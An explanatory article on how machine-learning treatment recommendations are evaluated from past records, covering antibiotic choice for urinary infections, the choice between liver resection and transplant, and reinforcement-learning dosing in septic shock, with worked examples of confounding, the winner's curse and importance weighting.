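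Physicians don't have that result when they first prescribe, because a culture takes two to four days. Until then they treat "empirically", based on the patient's history and their own experience. A narrow-spectrum drug may fail because the bacteria resist it. A broad-spectrum drug acts on more kinds of bacteria and is more likely to work, but heavy use breeds resistance and makes later infections harder to treat. US guidelines recommend nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (trimethoprim-sulfa for short) as first-line drugs, and fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin, which can damage tendons and nerves, as second-line drugs. CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment* reports that US clinicians nonetheless prescribed fluoroquinolones in more than 40% of uncomplicated cases.

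### Scoring the drug nobody gave

Five invented patients show what the laboratory adds. "Works" means that the drug stopped the patient's bacteria in the laboratory.

| Patient | Nitrofurantoin | Trimethoprim-sulfa | Ciprofloxacin | Physician's choice | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | works | ciprofloxacin | nitrofurantoin |
| B | works | fails | works | trimethoprim-sulfa | nitrofurantoin |
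| C | fails | works | works | trimethoprim-sulfa | nitrofurantoin |
| D | works | fails | fails | ciprofloxacin | nitrofurantoin |
| E | works | works | works | trimethoprim-sulfa | trimethoprim-sulfa |

The physicians chose an ineffective drug for B and D and used ciprofloxacin twice. The algorithm chose an ineffective drug only for C and never used ciprofloxacin.

Most treatment records would fill in only the column for the drug each patient took, so researchers could score the algorithm directly only on patient E, where it agreed with the physician. Here they can also look up the results for the other four. This also avoids confounding by indication, because the laboratory tests every drug in the same way, whatever the physician prescribed and why. The main exception is a patient who starts treatment before giving the sample, since the drug may already have killed the bacteria susceptible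 to it. In the Boston data described next, only about 1% of prescriptions came before the day of the sample.

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) call this situation "fully observed outcomes" in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. The term slightly overstates what is known, since the laboratory observes what happens to the bacteria, not to the patient.

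### Boston: fewer mismatches and fewer broad drugs

*A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used records from two Boston hospitals. The patients were women aged 18 to 55 with uncomplicated infections, whose physicians had prescribed exactly one of four drugs (the two first-line drugs and two fluoroquinolones). The researchers trained the algorithm on 10,053 patients from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,629 different patients from 2014 to 2016.

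The algorithm uses a separate model for each drug to estimate the probability that the drug will work, based on the patient's age, past infections, past antibiotics, other illnesses and similar data. A decision rule then compares each probability with a cut-off for that drug and recommends a first-line drug if one passes. As Boominathan and colleagues describe the rule, it also recommends a first-line drug if no drug passes. The cut-offs reflect how much risk of failure a physician will accept to avoid using broader drugs. MIT News' *Algorithm reduces use of riskier antibiotics for UTIs* gives 10% as a plausible limit for a urinary infection and 1% for some bloodstream infections, which are far more likely to kill.

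Boominathan and colleagues studied the same patients and tried several ways of setting the balance. Their paper also gives the resistance rate for each drug, so readers can work out how well giving everyone nitrofurantoin would have worked.

| Who or what chose the drug | Bacteria resisted the drug | Drug was second-line |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Kanjilal and colleagues' algorithm | 9.8% | 11% |
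| Boominathan and colleagues' cut-off rule, with second-line use close to the physicians' | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| The same rule, with second-line use almost eliminated | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

Kanjilal and colleagues' algorithm produced 18% fewer mismatches (drugs that the bacteria resisted) and 67% fewer second-line prescriptions than the physicians did. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin, shown in the last row, also beats the physicians on both measures and needs no algorithm. Compared with that strategy, the algorithm avoids about 12 mismatches per 1,000 patients but uses 110 second-line prescriptions. CIDRAP reports that following the US guidelines as well as possible would have led to 10.7% mismatches. So most of the fall in second-line use comes from firmly preferring first-line drugs, which physicians could do by following a guideline. Some patients can't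 take nitrofurantoin, because of an allergy for example, but that limits the algorithm's advice too.

Prediction helps more when physicians are willing to use second-line drugs for some patients, because it can direct those drugs to the people who need them. In the third row, second-line use is about the same as the physicians', and mismatches fall from 11.9% to 8.9%. The physicians hardly matched drugs to patients. The published resistance rates imply that randomly shuffling their prescriptions among the same women would have produced about 12.2% mismatches.

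The algorithm also shifts risk between patients, which the averages don't show. In 1,157 cases the physician chose a second-line drug and the algorithm a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked in 1,066 of them (92%), only slightly more than the 89% of all test samples in which nitrofurantoin worked. In the other 91 cases, the patient would have received a drug that their bacteria resisted, and the physician's broader drug would probably have worked in many of them. The algorithm also found a working first-line drug for 183 of the 392 patients whose physicians had chosen a first-line drug that failed. Results improve overall, but some patients do worse, partly for the sake of future patients who will need the broader drugs. How much of that risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which the cut-offs at least make explicit.

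### Israel: the same drugs, given to different patients

Yelin, Snitser and colleagues (2019) used far more data in *Personal clinical history predicts antibiotic resistance of urinary tract infections*. Their data came from Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli health insurer and provider with about two million members, and covered 711,099 positive urine samples from 315,047 patients over ten years and more than five million antibiotic purchases. They trained their models on the first nine years and tested them on the tenth.

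A patient's history remained informative for a long time. Six months after a sample resistant to a drug, a new sample was typically more than three times as likely to be resistant to it as one taken six months after a sensitive sample. Buying ciprofloxacin raised the odds of resistance to it even two years later. A busy physician would struggle to weigh all this for six drugs at once, and may not have the records at hand. The AUC for predicting resistance ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 depending on the drug, which is good but not exceptional.

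Yelin and colleagues compared the algorithm with physicians on the 11,952 test-year cases in which the patient bought an antibiotic on the day of the sample, before any result could exist.

| How the drug was chosen | Bacteria resisted the drug |
|---|---|
| At random, each of six drugs equally likely | 10.2% |
| Physicians' prescriptions shuffled among the patients | 9.4% |
| Physicians | 8.5% |
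| Algorithm, using each drug as often as the physicians did | 5.9% |
| Algorithm, free to choose any drug | 5.1% |

The free algorithm picks the drug with the lowest predicted risk of resistance. Its drawback is that it favours drugs such as ciprofloxacin that physicians hold back so that bacteria stay sensitive to them. The constrained version adds a penalty to each drug and adjusts the penalties until the overall mix matches the physicians'. It can only redistribute the same drugs among the same patients, so a general preference for one drug can't explain its advantage. This makes it the clearest evidence in either study that predicting resistance for each patient improves the choice. Compared with shuffling the drugs among patients, the physicians' choices lowered mismatches by 0.9 percentage points and the constrained algorithm's lowered them by 3.5.

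The gain may not be as large in other places. When Boominathan and colleagues tried the constrained method on the Boston patients, mismatches fell only from 11.9% to 10.6%, a reduction of 11% compared with 30% in Israel. The Boston researchers had a much smaller training set, and their patients were younger women with uncomplicated infections, who probably had less history to learn from. The two studies' mismatch rates also aren't comparable, because laboratories grade some bacteria as "intermediate", which the Boston team counted as resistant and the Israeli team counted as sensitive.

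### What a culture leaves out

Both studies cover only patients whose clinicians sent a urine sample to a laboratory. Yelin and colleagues note that physicians may treat a simple infection without a culture, and are more likely to order one if they suspect resistance or if a first drug has failed. The bacteria in the records would then be more resistant than average, and the studies would overstate how often physicians choose badly. The Israeli data also include only positive cultures. In a clinic, a tool would also have to advise on patients who have similar symptoms but whose urine would grow nothing, and who should not get an antibiotic.

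Patients can recover on a drug that the bacteria resist, and can fail to recover on one that works in the laboratory, for instance because they don't finish the course. A drop from 8.5% to 5.9% means 26 fewer mismatches per 1,000 patients. If half of those 26 patients would have recovered on the mismatched drug anyway, and the replacement drug cured all 26, there would be 13 fewer treatment failures. Neither study measured the actual reduction in failures.

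A culture also does not show side-effects. To compare treatments more broadly, Jones, Shih and colleagues, a group that included two of the Boston researchers, later went back to ordinary outcome records in *Reassessing the management of uncomplicated urinary tract infection*. They used causal inference, which tries to adjust for the differences between patients who received different drugs. According to ContagionLive's *Machine Learning Validates Guidelines for Treating UTI* (2025), the analysis supported the existing US guidelines, which date from 2011. But it depends on having identified the right confounders, which was not necessary with the laboratory results.

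The Boston and Israeli comparisons count a prescription as correct if the bacteria were sensitive to the drug, regardless of whether resistance appears later. *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections* examined 136,047 urinary infections treated with a drug to which the bacteria were sensitive. Some patients later came back with an infection that resisted the drug. The risk was much higher if the patient had previously carried bacteria resistant to it, even up to four years earlier.

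Records also can't show whether physicians would take the advice. Boominathan and colleagues tried to make that more likely by training a version that leaves the easier cases to the physician. When it left 85% of cases alone instead of 45%, its advantage in the remaining cases grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points for mismatches, and from 20 to 29 points for second-line use. Physicians might pay more attention to each interruption if there were fewer of them, but no physicians used the tool in the study. David Sontag, one of the Boston researchers, told MIT News that the team had made an "apples-to-apples" comparison with clinicians, which is fair as far as coverage goes. The team also said that only a randomised trial could prove the algorithm useful, and planned to run one.

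### The INSPIRE trials

Physicians in the INSPIRE trials did receive advice based on predicted resistance, although from a different model and about different patients. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) randomised 59 US community hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare. The trial included 127,403 adults admitted with a urinary infection who were not critically ill. Their average age was 69, compared with 34 in Boston. After an 18-month baseline period, the intervention ran for 15 months, from April 2019 to June 2020.

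The researchers had built the risk model from the records of 304,584 patients. It splits patients into ever smaller groups by factors such as past antibiotics, earlier resistant infections and nursing home stays, and estimates the chance that an infection needs a broad-spectrum drug. The software calculated the risk in both groups of hospitals, but only the intervention group's clinicians saw a prompt. The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a urinary infection in the patient's first three days in hospital and the patient's risk of having the relevant resistant bacteria was below 10%. The clinician could switch to ceftriaxone, a standard drug, with one click, or keep the original order. The intervention hospitals also received extra education, monthly coaching calls and reports on their clinicians' prescribing.

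The main outcome was days of broad-spectrum treatment during the first three days in hospital, where a day on two such drugs counted as two. This fell from 392 to 326 per 1,000 patient-days in the intervention hospitals and rose from 431 to 446 in the comparison hospitals. After allowing for variation between hospitals, the researchers estimated a reduction of 17.4% (95% confidence interval 11.2% to 23.2%).

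The intervention did not appear to harm patients. In the intervention group, 3.7% went to intensive care and 10.0% later needed a broader antibiotic, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% in the other group. The average stay was 6.5 days with the intervention and 6.3 without it. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the confidence interval for transfers to intensive care includes a rate up to 12% higher with the intervention. The main analysis also left out patients who moved to intensive care in the first two days, when an inadequate antibiotic could already be doing harm, although adding back those who moved on the second day barely changed the results.

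It is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the model. Clinicians switched drugs in 267 of the 2,592 cases in which they saw the prompt (10.3%). Most of the change happened before the prompt, because clinicians in the intervention hospitals ordered a broad-spectrum drug first for 13.3% of patients, compared with 18.8% in the other hospitals. That gap is equivalent to about 1,550 patients, nearly six times the number of switches. Part of it probably existed before the trial, since the intervention hospitals already used fewer of these drugs. Clinicians may also have learned from earlier prompts or wanted to avoid the next one. The education and feedback may account for most of the reduction, but the trial tested them together with the prompts, so it can't separate their effects.

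The model also put more than 94% of patients in the low-risk group. A fixed message that most patients don't need a broad-spectrum drug would have given nearly all of them the same advice as the model. Similarly, in the Boston study, prescribing nitrofurantoin to everyone did almost as well as the algorithm. To measure what individual predictions add, a trial would have to compare hospitals that receive prompts based on the risk model with hospitals that receive a fixed reminder, and give both groups the same education and feedback.

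The programme has also worked for other infections. The same hospitals took part in a second trial, on pneumonia, which Gohil, Septimus and colleagues report in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*. The reduction in broad-spectrum use was 28.4%, and the two trials together included more than 200,000 patients (The Hospitalist, 2024). Length of stay and time to intensive care did not differ significantly (*INSPIRE Trial Improving Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, 2024). Two further cluster-randomised trials, in abdominal infections and in skin and soft tissue infections, also found significant reductions (NIH Collaboratory, *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics*, 2025). UCI Health, where the lead investigator works, reports reductions of 17% to 35% across all four trials, which included more than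 500,000 patients. A follow-up analysis suggests that the reduction lasts beyond the first days of a hospital stay, because clinicians tend to stay with the drug they started (ContagionLive, 2025).

These trials are strong evidence that hospitals can cut broad-spectrum prescribing with a package of this kind. They don't directly confirm the Boston or Israeli algorithms, because those choose among several drugs for people who are mostly not in hospital, and much of their expected benefit is fewer mismatches, which INSPIRE did not set out to reduce. The trials' main outcome, days of broad-spectrum treatment, is also a process measure. It doesn't measure resistance or complications from antibiotics, which less broad-spectrum treatment is expected to reduce.

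### Agreement with specialists

Some researchers judge a tool by how often it agrees with physicians. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) asked 194 physicians in Lima to choose treatments for real urinary infections, and collected 224 answers on 42 cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes OneChoice, a commercial system that combines machine learning with human review. The physicians' first choice agreed with the system's in 50.9% of all answers, 65.7% of those from infectious disease specialists and 44.2% of those from other physicians.

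An agreement rate of 50.9% does not by itself show whether the tool chooses well. In the invented table above, the algorithm agrees with the physicians on one patient in five and makes half as many mistakes as they do. A tool that copied physicians perfectly would score 100% and never correct their mistakes. The higher agreement with specialists is more informative, since specialists presumably choose better on average, but the tool and the specialists could still be making the same mistakes.

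The Lima researchers therefore judged the disagreements against the views of an outside panel of experts, who did not know which recommendation came from the software. The panel favoured OneChoice in 102 of 110 cases. The disagreements alone show which side the panel preferred overall, because identical answers get identical marks, but they don't show how often both sides were wrong. The panel had already assessed the same cases for an earlier study, in which its members agreed with OneChoice more than with general-purpose language models, so its preference this time was partly predictable.

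The physicians in Lima also had a different task from those in Boston and Israel, because they could see the culture results. With those results, it is fairly easy to pick a drug that works in the laboratory. The remaining questions are whether a narrower drug would do, what dose to give and for how long. An answer counted as agreement only if the drug, dose, interval and duration all matched. Laboratory results can't settle most of those questions, which is a good reason to ask experts. Agreement can show that a tool gives advice specialists would recognise as sensible, which may be useful where patients have no access to a specialist. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues call for prospective studies to find out whether patients who follow the advice recover more often, since agreement with experts can't show this.

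## Choosing between liver resection and transplant: a survival gain calculated from records

Surgeons can't treat the same liver cancer in two ways and compare the results, whereas a laboratory can test one urine sample against many antibiotics. Hepatocellular carcinoma is the most common cancer that starts in the liver. When doctors find it early, they can cut out the tumour (resection) or replace the whole liver (transplant). A transplant also removes the diseased tissue in which new tumours tend to grow, but it requires a donor and lifelong drugs to suppress the immune system.

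Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning–Based Selection of Resection vs Transplant and Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, built a model to choose between the two operations. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.46 for treatment guided by the model compared with the treatment patients actually had. A hazard ratio is one group's death rate divided by another's, so patients would die at less than half the rate if the model guided their treatment. Targeted Oncology's *Machine Learning Model May Optimize Treatment Selection and Survival in HCC* (2025) reported this as a 54% reduction in mortality risk from following the model's recommendations, although the model had not guided any patient's treatment.

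### How the researchers calculated the gain

The data came from Korea's national cancer registry and covered 3,915 patients, of whom 3,619 had a resection and 296 a transplant between 2008 and 2018. The researchers used 70% of the records to train one model on transplant patients and another on resection patients, and tested the models on the rest. Each model uses 30 variables, such as age, liver function and tumour size, to predict whether a patient will die within three years. The AUC was 0.82 for the transplant model and 0.79 for the resection model. Among 614 patients at a Seoul hospital, the AUCs were 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. Each model therefore predicts fairly well which patients will die after the operation it was trained on.

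The researchers ran each patient's data through both models and recommended the operation with the lower predicted risk. This was resection for 221 of the 296 patients who had had a transplant, and a transplant for 701 of the 3,619 who had had a resection. They then converted the predicted risk under the recommended operation into an estimated survival curve and compared it with patients' actual survival. The hazard ratio was 0.46 overall, 0.15 among transplant patients and 0.49 among resection patients. The article describes no matching or weighting to make the two groups comparable, so the only adjustment is the models' use of the 30 variables.

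A check on the model's recommendations casts doubt on these ratios. For 2,993 of the 3,915 patients (76%), the model recommended the operation they had already had, so its advice could not have changed their survival. In the resection group, the whole gain must come from the 701 patients whom the model would have sent for a transplant. For the death rate to fall that far, about half of all deaths in the group would have to be among these 701, even if transplants prevented every one of those deaths. It seems more likely that the estimated curves are too optimistic, even for patients whose treatment would stay the same. The researchers could test this by calculating the hazard ratio for the 2,993 alone, which should be close to 1 if the curves are accurate, but the article does not report it.

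Choosing the lower of two uncertain predictions creates some of this optimism. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% with either operation, and each model is equally likely to predict 20% or 40%. Three of the four possible pairs of predictions include a 20%, so the lower prediction averages 25%. The patient appears to gain five percentage points from a choice that makes no difference. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that researchers usually score decision rules with model predictions, and that training a second model on separate data for scoring often fails to remove the false gain. Kim and colleagues used the same two models to pick the operation and to predict its result, and their overall figure includes the training patients. The models were not trained on the Seoul patients, but the result of every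 recommended operation was still a model prediction.

### When healthier patients get the recommended treatment

Researchers could avoid that problem by comparing the real outcomes of patients whose treatment happened to match an algorithm's recommendation with those of patients whose treatment didn't. However, confounding by indication can create a large difference between these groups even when treatment has no effect.

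Suppose there are 1,000 fit patients and 1,000 frail ones, and that 20% of the fit patients and 60% of the frail ones die whatever their treatment. Physicians give transplants to 800 of the fit patients and 200 of the frail ones. An algorithm recommends a transplant for everyone.

| | Transplant (physician and algorithm agree) | No transplant (they disagree) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 160 of 800 die (20%) | 40 of 200 die (20%) |
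| Frail | 120 of 200 die (60%) | 480 of 800 die (60%) |
| All | 280 of 1,000 die (28%) | 520 of 1,000 die (52%) |

Mortality is 28% where the physician and the algorithm agreed and 52% where they disagreed. The transplants saved nobody. Mortality is lower in the first group only because it has a larger share of fit patients, which makes following the algorithm seem to cut deaths almost in half. External validation wouldn't reveal this error if physicians at the second hospital also preferred to transplant fit patients.

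If the records show who was fit, researchers can compare patients within each row, where the difference disappears. They can also weight each patient by one divided by the chance of getting the treatment that patient got. Fit patients had an 80% chance of a transplant, so each fit transplant patient counts 1.25 times. Frail patients had a 20% chance, so each frail transplant patient counts five times. The weighted transplant group then represents 1,000 fit and 1,000 frail patients, of whom 800 die (40%). The same calculation for patients without a transplant also gives 40%.

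Adjusting for fitness works only as well as the records describe it. Suppose physicians judge fitness correctly, but the records label 200 fit patients as frail and 200 frail patients as fit. Adjusting for the recorded label then gives a mortality of 31% with a transplant and 49% without, so most of the false benefit remains.

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 4o and two other models to recommend treatments for 13,614 Korean patients, whose physicians had already treated them without this advice. In early-stage cancer, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation died at a lower rate than the others (hazard ratio 0.63). In advanced cancer, they died at more than twice the rate (2.27). This is probably because the models often recommended surgery or other potentially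 curative treatment for early cancer, which physicians gave to patients with healthier livers, and drugs or supportive care for advanced cancer, which physicians gave to sicker patients. Weighting for recorded differences between patients moved the ratios closer to 1, to 0.85 and 1.51, but unrecorded differences could explain the remaining gaps in death rates.

Kim and colleagues also compared real outcomes among 180 patients with a low predicted risk from a transplant and a high predicted risk from resection. The 21 who had a transplant died at a much lower rate than the 159 who had a resection (hazard ratio 0.12). This is better evidence than the 0.46, because nobody's survival is simulated. But the transplant model had probably trained on most of those 21 patients, so it was more likely to label the survivors as low-risk. The difference was smaller among the Seoul patients (hazard ratio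 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.97). In both cohorts, patients with the opposite pattern of predicted risks did worse with a transplant. The models may therefore have detected a real difference between patients, but its size is very uncertain.

Unrecorded reasons for choosing an operation could also produce these results. In a commentary quoted by Targeted Oncology, the surgeons Varvara Kirchner and Timothy Pruett note that the study left out whether a surgeon could remove the tumour, where it was in the liver, and whether the patient's heart could withstand a transplant. It isn't obvious which way these omissions would bias the results. Transplant patients had smaller tumours than resection patients, but 6.8% of them had encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure), compared with 0.3% of resection patients. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confounding, but the article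 includes no estimate of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.

### Too few comparable transplants

The transplant model was trained on only about 207 patients, and many of the people it selects for a transplant are unlike them. Half of the 776 patients it selected had a tumour of 4 cm or more, while three quarters of actual transplant patients had one of 3.6 cm or less. In 107 of the 776, the cancer had grown into the portal vein, which usually rules out a transplant. The training data contain little or no evidence about how such patients would fare with a new liver.

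Weighting can't make up for this. If physicians transplant one in 200 patients of a certain kind, that one patient must represent all 200, and if they never transplant such patients, there is nobody to weight. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that when a new rule differs greatly from past practice, weighting gives much of the test data little influence. The problem gets worse when treatment takes several decisions in sequence, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together.

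Fitting a separate model for each operation can introduce another error. Modellers often limit overfitting by pulling a model's predictions towards the average, and *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) warns that this may affect the two models to different degrees. Suppose three quarters of patients have a 10% risk with either operation and the rest have a 50% risk, for an average of 20%. The resection model has plenty of data and predicts both risks correctly. The transplant model has little data, so its predictions are pulled halfway towards the average, to 15% and 35%. The tool would then recommend a transplant for every high-risk patient, predicting a gain of 15 percentage points when the true gain is zero.

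The liver study shows a similar pattern, because the patients selected for a transplant had larger tumours and poorer liver function. A real benefit from transplants in these patients would produce the same pattern, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

### Waiting lists and donors

Patients can choose to wait for a transplant, but some die or become too ill before they get one. *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* reports that about 16% to 24% of US candidates with this cancer dropped off the waiting list within a year, depending on their racial group and the period. Kim and colleagues included only people who had the operation, so their model predicts the risk after a transplant, which can be much lower than the risk after choosing to wait for one.

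Suppose 100 patients choose a transplant. Twenty drop off the waiting list, and 15 of them die within three years. The other 80 receive a transplant, and 16 of them die in the same period. Mortality in the records of completed transplants is 20%, but 31% of the patients who chose a transplant die. If mortality with resection is 25%, a model trained on those records would recommend a transplant, which is the worse option.

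Beumer, de Wilde and colleagues (2021), in *The Treatment Effect of Liver Transplantation versus Liver Resection for HCC*, found the same problem across the wider literature. Most studies that left out patients who dropped off the waiting list favoured transplants, while those that included them found similar five-year survival for the two operations. The bias is probably smaller in Korea, where most transplanted livers come from living donors and waits are shorter.

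The Korean researchers also excluded patients whose follow-up ended within three years for reasons other than death. They would keep a patient who died after one year but exclude one who was well after two years and then moved away. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) warns that exclusions based on later events can bias a comparison if treatment affects who drops out. Treatment could affect dropout here, because transplant patients need lifelong drugs and may stay in closer contact with their hospital.

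The supply of livers is another limit. Following the model would raise the number of transplants in the national cohort from 296 to 776. Kim and colleagues suggest that the number might fall, but their figures show a fall only at the Seoul hospital, from 314 to 127, where about half the patients had received a transplant. They acknowledge that the model's estimates apply only if either operation is available. When livers are scarce, a transplant for one patient can mean a longer wait for another, so adding up individual patients' predicted gains overstates the benefit. A fair evaluation would count deaths among everyone who needs a liver, including people without cancer.

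### Designing the analysis like a trial

Target-trial emulation can fix several of these faults. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. Here, they would include only patients who could have had either operation, a group that Beumer and colleagues put at 20% to 25% of surgical patients with this cancer. Follow-up would begin on the day of the decision, and deaths on the waiting list would count as deaths in the transplant group.

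Records often show the operation but not the earlier decision, so researchers can put a copy of each patient in each group and stop following a copy once the patient's care departs from that group's plan. They then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients. Such corrections can change a conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the hazard ratio was 0.56 with a naive design and 1.12 with an emulated trial. The second result was compatible with that of the real trial.

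Emulation doesn't remove confounding, so researchers must still adjust for it. In doing so, they assume that the records contain every important factor that affected both treatment and survival, that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment, and that their statistical models are correct. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026), which evaluates another model for choosing cancer treatment, lists the conditions its estimates depend on and weights patients by their chance of treatment. The liver study would be easier to judge if it had done the same.

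Emulations of cancer trials are too unreliable to settle a choice between two major operations. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation in oncology*, compared 21 emulations with the randomised trials they imitated, and only nine matched their trial on both effect size and statistical conclusion. Of 54 emulations of cancer treatments, 30 credited a treatment with the time patients had to survive before receiving it, an error that emulation is meant to prevent. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, replicated 141 trials using a US cancer registry and got hazard ratios that matched the trials' in 56% to 70% of analyses.

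Beumer and colleagues propose a method that depends less on measuring every confounder. Under the widely used Milan criteria, patients with a single tumour qualify for a transplant if it is smaller than 5 cm. Patients with tumours just below and just above that size should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in survival at 5 cm would mostly reflect the operation. The result would apply only to patients near the cut-off, and the method works only if doctors largely follow the criteria.

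Even a perfect analysis of these records couldn't show what happens when physicians have the tool. No prospective test of the liver model appears to have followed. Kim and colleagues conclude only that the model showed potential to improve survival in simulated analyses, and they call for prospective studies, including randomised trials in patients for whom the choice is borderline. Such trials would be hard to run. Beumer and colleagues cite a 2013 Cochrane review that found no randomised comparison of the two operations, and a later transplant trial that stopped early because too few patients joined and transplant policy changed.

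## Drug and fluid dosing in septic shock: estimating the value of a policy nobody followed

Treating septic shock takes dozens of decisions, unlike the single choice between resection and transplant. Septic shock lowers blood pressure so far that fluids alone don't restore it. Every few hours, intensive care doctors decide how much fluid to give through a vein and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, and too much can also damage them. Doctors disagree about the right balance and vary widely in what they give.

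Several research groups have used past records to look for a better dosing policy, meaning a rule that sets the dose for each condition a patient might be in. Each record shows the outcome of the whole sequence of doses a patient received. Hardly any patient received exactly the sequence a new policy would have chosen, so researchers have little direct evidence of how patients would fare under it.

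### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Researchers at Imperial College London, MIT and elsewhere published the best-known of these policies, the AI Clinician, in 2018. They used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time. Software can learn a game this way by playing millions of rounds and trying bad moves. Because it can't experiment like that on patients, the AI Clinician learned only from what doctors had already done.

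The developers used records from 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and kept a fifth for testing. They cut up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatment so far. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. The developers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible combinations at every step. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

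The developers then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses. The software uses these counts to work backwards from the final reward. Suppose that after a high vasopressor dose, 60% of patients in one state move to a better state worth 80 points and 40% move to a worse one worth −20. The high dose is then worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20) = 39.6 points, where 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards. If only 40% reach the better state after a low dose, that dose is worth 0.99 × (0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20) = 19.8 points, so the policy recommends the high dose. Changing the recommended dose in one state changes the value of the states that lead to it, so the software repeats the calculation until no recommendation changes. To keep the policy close to known practice, the developers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

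The policy was tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. It recommended less fluid than doctors had given and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened.

### Weighting patients by agreement with the policy

The developers also estimated how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the policy. This is off-policy evaluation, and their method, weighted importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Patient i gets a weight:

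w_i = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the treatment given ÷ physicians' probability of the treatment given)

The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, G_i:

Value = Σ w_i G_i ÷ Σ w_i

As in the transplant example, dividing by the physicians' probability gives extra weight to patients whose treatment is rare for their state.

Here are five invented patients with two decisions each. The policy is deterministic, meaning it always recommends the same treatment in the same state. It therefore assigns a probability of 1 to the treatment it recommends and 0 to any other.

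| Patient | Physicians' probabilities of the two treatments given | Matches the policy? | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | both times | 4 | +100 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.5 | both times | 2.5 | −100 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | only the first time | 0 | +100 |
| D | 0.2 and 0.5 | both times | 10 | +100 |
| E | 0.8 and 0.5 | only the second time | 0 | −100 |

The policy's estimated value is (400 − 250 + 1,000) ÷ 16.5, or about 70. The physicians' average is 20, so the policy looks much better. But if patient D had died, the estimate would have been −52. The effective sample size warns of this problem:

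Effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² ÷ Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is 16.5² ÷ (4² + 2.5² + 10²), or about 2.2, so the estimate is about as unstable as a plain average of two patients' outcomes.

Longer histories make this much worse. If doctors agree with a deterministic policy on 80% of decisions, independently each time, the chance that they agree on 20 decisions in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Only about 12 of 1,000 patients would count toward the estimate. A patient whose treatment matched the policy on 19 of the 20 decisions would have a weight of zero.

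To avoid weights of zero, the AI Clinician's developers evaluated a softened policy, in which doctors would follow each recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 dose combinations the remaining 1%. If that 1% is split evenly, a single mismatch multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.0004 instead of 0.99. Every patient then has some weight, but patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step, or nearly every step, still dominate the result.

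In the 128 units, the median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the physicians. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients die, and fewer once the discount is included. The actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. If the estimate were right, the policy would have at least halved deaths by changing two treatments. Attempts to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for over a decade, so a result that large is more likely to reflect a fault in the estimate than a real benefit.

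The comparison also depended on how the developers modelled physicians' behaviour. When they repeated it with 500 versions of that model, the policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the physicians' upper limit in only 66.4% of versions.

### Why giving no drugs can score well

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined these methods in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using records of 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. Three of the researchers had also helped develop the AI Clinician. The group trained a similar policy and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, because doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even with a policy that always chose the doctors'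 most common treatment for each state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

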